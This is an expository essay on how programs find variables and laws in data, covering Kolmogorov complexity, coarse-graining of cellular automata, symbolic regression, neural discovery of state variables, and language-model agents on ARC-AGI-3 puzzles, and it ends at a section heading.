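A more ambitious search would consider every possible description, not just groupings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program. Most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

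No program can calculate this length for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that uses it to calculate the complexity of each string in order, and prints the first string whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But the second program contains only the first program, a few extra lines and the number one million, so it might be 10,000 bits long. (If it is longer than a million bits, we can choose a larger number, which takes only a few more bits to write.) The second program would therefore print a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction.

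A search can still find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached the shortest, because some shorter program may still be running and might yet print the string. Proof doesn't help much either, because Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system of mathematics has a limit, and the system can't prove that a particular string's shortest program is longer than that limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

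The principle of minimum description length (MDL) avoids the problem by considering only a set of candidate models chosen in advance. It selects the model H that minimises

L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and the second term is the number of bits needed to write down the data, x, with the model's help. A complicated model wins only if it shortens the data by more than its own length.

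Suppose MDL is used to choose between a fair coin and the correct two-state machine as models of a record of the even process. Encoding the record takes 1 bit per symbol with the coin and 0.667 bits on average with the machine. If the machine takes 50 more bits to describe than the coin, MDL selects the machine for records longer than about 150 symbols and the coin, which is the wrong model, for shorter ones.

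However, the result depends on choices that someone has to make. If we used a clumsier notation that took 80 more bits to describe the machine, MDL would need 240 symbols to select it. If the candidates included only forecasts from a fixed window of past symbols, MDL would select longer and longer windows as the record grew and never arrive at the two states. Finding the best candidate can also still be hard if there are too many to check.

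### Coarse-graining the elementary cellular automata

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) tried to find closed descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells and assigned a colour to each possible block pattern. They then ran the automaton for N steps and coloured the blocks again. If the old colours of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's new colour, the colours follow a rule of their own.

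The number of colourings grows extremely fast with block size. Excluding the two that give every block the same colour, there are 14 two-colour schemes for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four, and over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every two-colour scheme for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a second method, which gives two of the possible blocks the same colour and then merges any other colours that this forces together. For blocks of five cells there are only 496 starting pairs, and trying them all will find a coarse-graining at that scale if one exists.

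They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the next cell is empty. The number of cars in each block of two cells follows its own rule, so one can track traffic jams without tracking individual cars. Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random. But if we divide the cells into blocks of three and record only whether each block is completely black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. If we replace a block in the starting row that isn't completely black with a different one that also isn't, the detailed pattern can change over an ever wider area, but the coarse pattern stays the same.

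The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work for these rules too, and that the failures were due to limited computing power.

This success rate is surprising, because a colouring has to satisfy far more conditions than it has free choices. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a valid two-colour scheme. A block of two cells has four possible states, so it acts like a single cell with four colours, yet only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata has such a scheme. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that this is because the rule for blocks is far from random. For blocks of five cells, a full table of the rule takes 163,840 bits, but the eight bits that specify the original rule determine all of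 it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny relative to its size, and the table is full of regularities that a coarse-graining can use.

In their experiments, the proportion of automata with a valid coarse-graining approached 100 per cent as this relative complexity fell. They conclude that almost all automata have a coarse-graining at some scale, but they haven't proved it, and some rules may have none.

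A valid coarse-graining may also be useless. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney note that many rules reduce to rule 0 or rule 255, under which all the cells become the same colour after one step. They found that tolerating some errors can give a better description. With blocks of two cells, the exact coarse-graining of rule 186 captures only triangles that soon disappear, while an approximate one captures the lasting diagonal stripes, although its predictions are sometimes wrong.

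### Does irreducibility extend to the large scale?

Wolfram suggested, based on numerical experiments, that most cellular automata with random-looking or complex behaviour are computationally irreducible, so nobody can forecast them much faster than by running them. He also argued that such systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists struggle so much with complex systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld object that the argument assumes we need to forecast every detail.

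Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet it can be coarse-grained to rule 0. No row of cells leads to the pattern 01010 under rule 110. If we colour blocks with that pattern black and all other five-cell blocks white, every block is white after the first coarse step and stays white.

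Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this forecast about a universal system, though correct, is trivial. They found a better example in a 14-colour universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik left part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives a four-colour description in which nothing ever changes. It records three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

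A system is universal if some questions about its cells are as hard as any computation, but other questions can still be easy. A coarse-graining can drop the details that carry out the computation. So Wolfram may be right that the cells are irreducible even if some higher-level descriptions are not.

The examples don't show that the descriptions we want are usually predictable, though. Someone using rule 110 as a computer wants to know the result of the computation, and the coarse-graining to rule 0 gives no information about it. Wolfram also accepted that irreducible systems can have some "superficial reducibility", which fairly describes the rule 110 example. Rule 146 is a more useful case, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

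### Undecidable properties of infinite magnets

Some higher-level properties are impossible to calculate in general. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proves this for the Ising model, a grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1. The grid's energy depends on the values of neighbouring spins and on any outside magnetic field. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest energy, and the magnetisation is the proportion of spins with the value 1.

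Their proof encodes a computation in the ground state of a magnet. They design small blocks of spins whose energy is lowest only when the spins on one edge are the correct output for the spins on the opposite edge. They repeat these blocks across an infinite grid so that each layer of the ground state represents one time step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting pattern. If the automaton is universal, the ground state contains the full history of a computation that may never end.

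They then add "magnifier" blocks, in which all the spins are 1 if a cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. These blocks are large enough to dominate the grid, so the magnetisation gives the proportion of the automaton's cells that are alive over its whole history. That proportion can depend on the result of the computation, for instance if one result sets off unlimited growth. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A general method for calculating the magnetisation would answer questions of this kind, so no such method exists. Gu and colleagues extend the argument to other properties, including the distance over which spins are correlated.

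The result rules out a single method for calculating the magnetisation of all periodic Ising grids, though physicists can solve many of them. It applies only to infinite grids. A finite grid of n spins has 2ⁿ arrangements, so a program could in principle compare the energies of all of them. The difficulty for finite grids is how long the computation takes, and *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties with NP-complete ones.

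Gu and colleagues reply, much as Batterman does, that physicists need infinite systems to understand finite ones. But their result limits this strategy. There can't be a general rule for how large a grid must be before its magnetisation is close to that of an infinite grid, because such a rule would let us calculate the infinite grid's magnetisation to any accuracy, which their result shows is impossible in general.

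The proof also covers only ground states, so it applies only at absolute zero, though Gu and colleagues expect it to extend to higher temperatures. Other physical questions about infinite systems are undecidable too. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes a 2015 proof that it is undecidable whether a quantum system of spins has a gap between its lowest energy and the energies above it.

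None of this prevents a program from discovering magnetisation as a variable in data, because the data include the spins, so the program doesn't need to derive them from their interactions.

### Observers with a limited budget

Kolmogorov complexity allows a program to run for as long as it likes, which no real observer can do. Finzi and colleagues therefore add a time limit to MDL. Among all programs that run within a time T and assign probabilities to the possible data X, they choose the program P that minimises

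|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the possible data. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with that budget can use. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret key into a long string of bits, shows why the time limit matters. If the key is 256 bits long and the output is a million, an observer with unlimited time could try every key, so the output contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty for that observer. If the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe, an observer with a realistic amount of time can do no better than treat the output as a million coin tosses. The time-bounded entropy is then close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

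Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up, over the course of training, how far the network's error is above its final level. The total is low if the error never falls, because there is nothing the network can learn, or if it falls at once, because there is little to learn. This method typically gives estimates several times higher than the more rigorous one, but the two usually rank data sets in a similar order.

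In one experiment, networks were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 15 was easy to predict, so its epiplexity and entropy were both low. Rule 30 had the highest possible entropy and no measurable epiplexity, because the networks learned nothing. Rule 54, which has moving particles, had high epiplexity and moderate entropy. All three rules are equally short to write down, so the length of a rule is a poor guide to how much structure an observer will find in its results.

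The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. The second format was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, presumably because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training, the networks given the position first were also better at judging which side was ahead.

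A larger budget can also reduce the amount of structure learned. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict a distant future state directly, while others could write out the states in between. On small budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that the direct networks learned more kinds of particle and collision as the budget grew, while the step-by-step networks learned the rule itself, which has a much shorter description. This fits the measurements, but epiplexity is a number of bits and doesn't identify the structures a network has learned.

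On this view, gliders are useful for forecasting the Game of Life only to someone who doesn't have time to run it. An observer with enough time needs just Conway's rule, while one with less time needs a longer description that covers gliders, blocks and what happens when they collide. (Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, which requires the gap between two such observers to grow without limit as the board gets larger.) For most natural data, nobody has enough computing power for the brute-force calculation, so Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure, not less.

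## Have programs found the variables and laws of physical systems from data?

Programs have recovered known physical laws from data many times and have occasionally found something new, but people have always supplied part of the answer. Pat Langley's program BACON rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law from measurements, as *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) recounts. A later program, LAGRANGE, searched for differential equations that fit data recorded from a system over time.

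Both programs started from variables that people had already chosen. A program that receives columns of pressure, volume and temperature only has to find that PV/T stays the same for a fixed amount of gas. People took far longer to develop the ideas of pressure and temperature. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, still lists discovering state variables as a challenge. State variables are a set of quantities that describe a system completely enough to predict it, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum.

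### A search for conserved quantities

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data* in *Science*. They tracked the motion of oscillators and pendulums, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), and looked for conserved quantities, which keep the same value as the system moves. Energy is an example when there is no friction.

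They used symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. The program starts with random formulas built from the measured variables, numbers and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It scores each formula against the data, discards the worst, and makes new ones by recombining and altering the best.

The scoring is harder than it sounds. The number 7 never changes, and neither does sin²θ + cos²θ, so a program that rewards constancy alone will return trivial answers. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change relative to one another. Take a mass on a spring, with position x and velocity v. Its energy is proportional to f = v² + ω²x², where ω sets the speed of the oscillation. Since f stays constant, the effects of a small change in x and the matching change in v must cancel, so

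dv/dx = −(∂f/∂x)/(∂f/∂v) = −ω²x/v.

The program can compare this prediction with the measured ratio. A formula with the wrong constant gives the wrong ratio. No prediction can be made from the number 7, because both of its derivatives are zero.

The program found the Hamiltonian of the double pendulum, which is the pendulum's total energy written in terms of its positions and motion. For some of the simpler systems it also found the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Schmidt and Lipson said it did this without any prior knowledge of physics.

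Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. They begin with a mathematical mistake. For systems with more than two variables, the published criterion predicts the ratio dx/dy for a pair of variables x and y as

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx).

Multiplying the denominator by dx/dy gives the numerator, so the expression equals dx/dy whatever f is. Every formula therefore gets a perfect score, and the score can't guide the search. Hillar and Sommer checked this with the published data for an oscillator. All the formulas they tried got the same score, while their own criterion, based on Hamilton's equations of motion, correctly singled out ½v² + 3x².

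Since the program did return sensible formulas, they infer that it really used a different criterion, like the one for the mass on a spring. For a coordinate x with velocity v, that criterion amounts to

(dv/dt) ∂f/∂v + v ∂f/∂x = 0,

which follows from Hamilton's equations. If one of the signs is reversed, the criterion becomes Newton's second law, provided the kinetic energy is a sum of separate terms of the form ½mv². The kinetic energy of a double pendulum has an extra term that mixes the two velocities. Hillar and Sommer suggest this is why the program found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian. They conclude that the criterion contained the physics the program was supposed to discover. (*Science* rejected their comment.)

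The objection is weaker for a single coordinate, where the equation requires only that f not change over time. Any search for conserved quantities has to assume this. With several coordinates, the equation also requires the terms for each coordinate to cancel separately, which conservation alone doesn't guarantee. In both cases, people had already chosen the angles and velocities as variables, so the program found only a formula that connects them.

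### Counting the variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal version 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues, including Lipson (by then at Columbia University), also tried to automate the choice of variables. They filmed nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp, a fire and an "air dancer", the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, although two numbers are enough to describe a single pendulum.

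They first trained a neural network to take two consecutive frames, compress them into a shorter list of numbers, and predict the next two frames. The network needs two frames because one doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The shorter list still had 64 or 8,192 numbers, and when the researchers simply made it as short as possible, the predictions failed.

Instead, they treated each list as a point and estimated how many dimensions the points actually occupied. If points lie along a curve, doubling the distance from one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of about 2^d. A program can therefore estimate d by counting neighbours at different distances. A second network then compressed each list to that many numbers.

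A double pendulum has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program estimated 4.7, which Lipson said the team thought was "close enough". The nearest whole number is 5, but Chen and colleagues got 4 by rounding to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. That pairing is a fact about mechanics, so the method used some prior knowledge of physics.

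Two follow-up studies no longer require the number of variables to be even. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) rounds its estimate of that number to the nearest whole number and looks for variables that change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also rounds its estimate to a whole number, but only for systems whose true number of variables is unknown. Otherwise, it gives the next network the true number.

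The compressed variables helped with forecasts in which the program fed its own predictions back in. For the double pendulum, the versions with 64 or 8,192 numbers soon produced blurred pictures or empty backgrounds. Predictions that passed through four variables were less accurate at each step but stayed recognisable for much longer. The best forecasts used the longer list for a few steps at a time, with a step through the four variables in between to keep the forecast from drifting.

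The variables were much harder to identify. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Chen told Columbia Engineering that the team was confident the set was valid because it gave good predictions. However, good predictions are weak evidence that a program has found the right law, since a network can predict orbits without having learned Newton's law of gravity.

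Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that the variables contained the physical information in a scrambled form. They trained another network to translate the variables into ordinary quantities, using known values for 30 per cent of the data. It recovered the double pendulum's angles to within about 10 degrees on average, but its errors for the two angular velocities were about 88 and 127 degrees per second.

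The program also found different variables every time it was restarted, though always the same number. We should expect this, because if angle and angular velocity predict the future, so do their sum and difference, and so does any other pair from which we can recover the originals. Prediction can therefore determine how many variables a system needs, but not which ones to use.

Kinetic and potential energy cannot replace a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they could. A pendulum can have the same two energies on its way up as on its way down, but its potential energy is about to rise in the first case and fall in the second. The current values of the two energies therefore don't determine their future values, which means they are not closed in the sense used for groupings of states.

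The program returned 8 variables for the air dancer, 8 for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire. Nobody knows the correct numbers, so these results are unconfirmed. They also describe only what the camera recorded, so a sharper recording of the same fire might need more variables.

*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* measures how interpretable such variables are by how well a simple formula describes them, and by their mutual information with the variables people use. The second measure can't be used for the fire, because people have no standard variables for describing it.

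### Variables that obey linear equations

Unfamiliar variables are easier to work with if they follow simple rules. In *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, Moore, Mann and Chen (2024) look for variables that follow linear equations, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables' present values. Such equations can be solved exactly. *npj Complexity* published the study in December 2025.

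The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system becomes linear if we follow enough functions of its state. Suppose two quantities change at each step according to

x′ = 0.5x

y′ = 0.8y + x².

The second rule is nonlinear because of the x². If we treat x² as a third variable, z, then z′ = 0.25z and y′ = 0.8y + z, and all three rules are linear.

We can also combine the variables into w = y + x²/0.55. Substituting the rules shows that w′ = 0.8w, so we can predict w indefinitely without knowing x or y. Mathematicians call w a Koopman eigenfunction. It is also a closed macrovariable, like the number of molecules on the left in the two-chamber gas.

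The list of extra variables may never end. If x is squared at each step (x′ = x²), then adding x² as a variable requires adding x⁴, which requires x⁸, and so on forever. But for positive x, the logarithm of x doubles at each step, so this one variable can replace the infinite list. Moore and colleagues train a neural network to find such variables.

The network turns a short stretch of past measurements into a few new variables. A linear rule moves these forward in time, and a second network converts them back into measurements. Training penalises prediction errors and any variable that grows exponentially. The researchers trained models with different numbers of variables and kept the smallest number beyond which adding more barely reduced the error. They describe this as a brute-force search and would like to replace it.

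| System | Original variables | Variables in the new linear model | Variables in earlier linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3 | not given |
| Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator, a particle with two resting places | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron | 4 | 3 | not given |
| Lorenz-96 model of the atmosphere, in a periodic state | 40 | 14 | not given |

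The new models are much smaller than earlier linear ones, but three of these five have more variables than the system they describe, so they simplify only the rules. The other two have simpler rules and fewer variables. Moore and colleagues suggest that one of Hodgkin and Huxley's four variables is redundant, at least for the kind of behaviour in their data.

The Duffing oscillator behaves like a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys. A linear system can't have exactly two resting points, so the program found a variable that stays almost constant over time and whose value depends on which valley the ball will end up in. Plotting this variable against the starting position and velocity shows the spiral boundary between the two outcomes. Nobody had told the program to look for this boundary. The same method also found one for a real magnetic pendulum.

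The method works less well on chaotic systems. For a real double pendulum, adding variables made little difference to the error, so the researchers had no clear reason to prefer one number of variables to another. Moore and colleagues attribute this to a known mismatch between chaotic systems and linear models with finitely many variables.

*AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025), a Pratt School of Engineering news release about the study, says the program can simplify systems with hundreds or thousands of variables, but the largest system in the preprint has 40. Chen emphasises in the release that the results are interpretable, which is true of the linear equations. But a neural network defines their variables, so a scientist still has no formula that connects those variables with the measurements.

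### Keeping what matters far away

Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel worked on a different kind of simplification in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group* (2018). Physicists explain why fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points by repeatedly coarse-graining a system. They have to decide which details to keep at each step, which can be the hardest part when the system is unfamiliar.

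Koch-Janusz and Ringel keep the variables that carry the most information about distant parts of the system. They divide a lattice into a small block of sites, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer, then look for the coarse variable H, computed from the block, that maximises the mutual information I(H; E). They leave the buffer out of E because neighbouring sites share a lot of information that has no effect at large scales.

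A toy calculation shows why this favours sensible variables. Suppose the environment points up or down with equal probability, and each of three spins in a block independently agrees with it 70 per cent of the time. Together, the three spins carry 0.305 bits about the environment. If we can keep only one bit from the block, these are some of the options:

| Coarse variable | Information about the environment (bits) |
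|---|---|
| Majority of the three spins | 0.247 |
| Direction of one spin | 0.119 |
| Whether the number of up spins is odd or even | 0.003 |

The majority variable ranks first by a wide margin. The variable for whether the number is odd or even ranks last, although Causal Emergence 2.0 gave the analogous variable a perfect score in the two-chamber gas.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel used neural networks to estimate the probabilities and find the best variable from samples of a lattice. For two-by-two blocks of spins in the two-dimensional Ising model, the program weighted the four spins equally. This is essentially the "block spin" that Leo Kadanoff introduced in 1966, in which one large spin represents the overall direction of a group. They also repeated the step to estimate the exponent for how the correlation length grows near the critical temperature, and their value agreed with the exact answer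 of 1.

They also tested the method on a lattice covered with domino-like pairs, where the right coarse variables are less obvious and resemble an electric field. They added spins that were strongly correlated with their immediate neighbours but irrelevant at a distance. The program ignored these spins and found the field. A method that looked only for the most conspicuous local pattern could have missed it.

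Physicists already knew both answers. People also supplied the lattice, the size of the block, the width of the buffer and the number of coarse variables. The most important input was the criterion, by which details are relevant if they have effects far away. An engineer concerned about a single faulty site would need a different criterion.

### Correcting the theory of a dusty plasma

The clearest example of new physics comes from a group at Emory University that studied dusty plasma, an ionised gas with small solid particles floating in it. The particles become electrically charged and push and pull on one another, while the ions and electrons around them weaken, or screen, these forces. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes how the group tracked the particles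 in three dimensions and trained neural networks to infer the forces.

The researchers built a good deal of physics into the networks. They assumed that each particle's acceleration comes from interactions with other particles, a force from its surroundings, and drag from the gas, and they used separate networks for these three. They also built in the experiment's symmetries and allowed the particles to differ in size.

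They didn't assume that two particles exert equal and opposite forces. Ions flowing past a particle leave a wake behind it, so one particle can attract another that repels it. (This doesn't violate Newton's third law, because the plasma carries the missing momentum.)

The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the particles' accelerations. As a check, the researchers calculated the particles' masses from the model in two independent ways, and the results agreed. The force law is a higher-level description because it leaves out the many ions and electrons that produce the forces. The model's accuracy suggests that this description is nearly closed under the conditions of the experiment.

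Larger particles carried more charge, but the charge was not proportional to the radius, contrary to what theorists had often assumed, and the relation depended on the state of the plasma. In the model, the distance over which the force fades also depended on the size of the particles, contrary to another common assumption.

The program produced force curves accurate enough for the researchers to measure charge and screening and notice that the theory was wrong, but it did not invent those two concepts. People had decided in advance what each network stood for, so they knew what its output meant. This may be why the result was easy to understand, unlike the unidentified variables of the double pendulum.

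Other methods return an explicit formula. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) applies sparse identification to simulated data. This method selects a few terms for the formula from a list that a person has prepared. Simulated data is a good test of the method, but it can only reveal forces that were programmed into the simulation.

### Language models that propose rules

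Since at least 2024, researchers have also used language models to write hypotheses as computer programs. A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of terms, so it can propose almost any rule a programmer could write. It also draws on what it learned from human texts, so it is hard to list everything that people supplied.

Much of the work from 2026 uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation with no stated rules or goals. A player has to work out what the objects are and how they behave, which is similar to finding the variables and laws of a physical system, though the games are not physical systems.

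*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of a game, checks it against all observations so far, and plans with it. The agent also rewrites the model in simpler terms, as a practical substitute for minimum description length. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), examines which of these steps the agent needs.

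In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tsinghua University, also turn the learned rules into mathematics. In their system, AWM, a language model explores the game and writes hypotheses in Python, each with a test that can be run on every recorded move. If a hypothesis fails, the model must revise or withdraw it before making another move. AWM then reorganises the surviving hypotheses into types of object and shared rules, and finally translates the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

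In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins by filling every slot with the right colour. The agent wrote eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button, then found that every button rearranges the tiles and replaced all eleven with a single rule. In a test, that rule caught all 55 false transitions that the original hypotheses had caught, and 21 more.

The shared rule also led to a useful macrovariable, the number of tiles of each colour, which stays constant because the player's moves only rearrange tiles. If someone recolours the only yellow tile and a slot still needs yellow, the level can't be won. AWM proved this in Lean without trying every sequence of moves.

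With Claude Opus 5, AWM completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 99.9 out of 100. The same model scored 40.7 under the standard conditions, in which it can't run code. But high scores don't require AWM's algebra, because other systems that run code did about as well as AWM. Rodionov's later agent scored 99.0, and GPT-6 Astra with an adapter and Memento 3 both scored 100.

AWM's final winning runs took 7,448 actions, 43 per cent of the human baseline of 17,135. But in 22 of the 25 games, the agent had already explored in earlier sessions. Across all sessions, it used 24,604 actions, 44 per cent more than the baseline.

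Pan and colleagues found better evidence that the reorganisation was worthwhile when they froze the rules for one game and tested them on screens from random play that the agent had never seen. The original hypotheses accepted 67 to 70 per cent of the valid moves, and the reorganised rules accepted over 99 per cent. In the terms of the debate over patterns, the simpler rules were more projectible, meaning they worked better beyond the data in which the agent found them.

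Pan and colleagues also made two levels impossible by setting the action budget one unit too low. AWM, now using Claude Opus 5.5, produced a proof of impossibility in all six runs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary coding tools, produced none in twelve runs. The comparison favours AWM somewhat, because its procedure calls for Lean proofs and it started with a Lean template, while the others only had to justify their verdicts.

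A valid proof can also give a wrong answer if it starts from incorrect rules. In two of the six runs, AWM proved that winning would cost more than it does, because its rules left out moves that the game allows. In one of them, it had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it. When the researchers revealed only that a lower-cost win existed, the agent found the faulty rules and corrected both figures. The researchers knew about the lower-cost wins because they could search the game's program exhaustively, which nobody can do with nature.

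The games are also simpler than most physical systems in ways that help the agent. They are deterministic, the possible actions are discrete, and the result of each action appears immediately. Pan and colleagues say they have not yet tested AWM on random processes, delayed feedback or systems with more hidden state.

### Inputs and results

| Case | What people supplied | What the program found | Was it new? |
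|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Lipson | angles, positions and velocities; the operations allowed in a formula; a criterion that may contain laws of mechanics | formulas for energy and some Lagrangians | no |
| Chen and colleagues | videos; for the count, the fact that positions and velocities come in pairs | the number of variables, and variables that people could only partly identify | the counts for the fire, lava lamp and air dancer were, but nobody has confirmed them |
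| Moore and colleagues | measured variables; the requirement of linear equations; a penalty on exponential growth | small linear models and the boundaries between outcomes | the variables were, but not the underlying laws |
| Koch-Janusz and Ringel | samples from a lattice; the block, the buffer and the number of coarse variables; the criterion of distant information | block spins, a critical exponent and an effective field | no |
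| Emory group | tracked particles; three kinds of force; symmetries | accurate forces, from which people measured charge and screening | yes, it corrected two theoretical assumptions |
| Pan and colleagues | a trained language model; access to the games; a format for rules and proofs | objects, rules, conserved counts and proofs | no, because designers had written the rules, though the agent did not have them |

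## Are some patterns in data real and others not?

A program that tries enough formulas will find one that fits its data, even if the data are random. People also see patterns that mean nothing. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of a hill on Mars that looks like a face in a photograph taken by the spacecraft Viking 1 in 1976. Philosophers have proposed tests to separate real patterns from accidents, mostly based on how well a pattern compresses data or predicts new data. McAllister argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) that none of these tests works.

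In 1988, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. If we melt several samples of lead, the thermometer readings will differ slightly because of impurities and the limits of the instrument. These readings are data, and no theory of lead explains each one. A theory can explain the melting point, about 327°C, which is a stable phenomenon, and the readings are evidence of it. Data contain many patterns, but on this view the world contains relatively few phenomena, so we need to know which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. McAllister objected in 1997 that Bogen and Woodward had no coherent way to identify these patterns.

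### Compression and betting

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real even if neuroscientists never find them as separate items in the brain. He answers that beliefs are patterns in what people do, and explains this using simpler patterns.

He starts with six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also added noise. One picture is nearly perfect, two have about a quarter of their dots wrong, and in another the noise hides the bars completely.

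Sending a picture dot by dot, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of that description. For the nearly perfect picture, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. But it takes 10 bits to identify one dot out of 900, so the list is as long as the bit map once 90 dots are wrong. A more efficient code that uses the error rate needs only about 730 bits even when 225 dots are wrong, so the bars are a real pattern in the noisier pictures too. (The length of the shortest possible description is the picture's Kolmogorov complexity.) If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett is then reluctant to say that the bars are there, even though the same program printed them.

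Dennett requires a code to work for every possible picture. Otherwise, one could name a picture "A" and send just that letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so their names would need about 900 bits each.

He also describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong, say, a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in Jones's errors, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his easier calculations let him make more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the calculations take.

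Two patterns can even lead to different predictions about important cases. Suppose Jones and Brown each have a set of beliefs and desires that explains most of what their acquaintance Ella does. They might disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself, and yet predict her behavior equally well overall. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. An interpretation still has to predict successfully, though, and nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers claim to see in events.

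His other main example is Conway's Game of Life. Its cells never move, but patterns of cells called "gliders" travel across the grid, and configurations called "eaters" can destroy a glider in four steps. People have worked out how to use such parts to build a general-purpose computer of about 10¹³ cells that could play chess. An observer who realised it was playing chess could predict the next stream of gliders by working out a good move, without following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the computer might play badly or stray debris might break it. Dennett thinks we accept the same kind of risk when we predict people from their beliefs.

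*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) uses a noisy checkerboard to argue that if a pattern's reality depends on an acceptable margin of error, then a fundamental theory, which allows no error, will not include the checkerboard.

### Stricter tests

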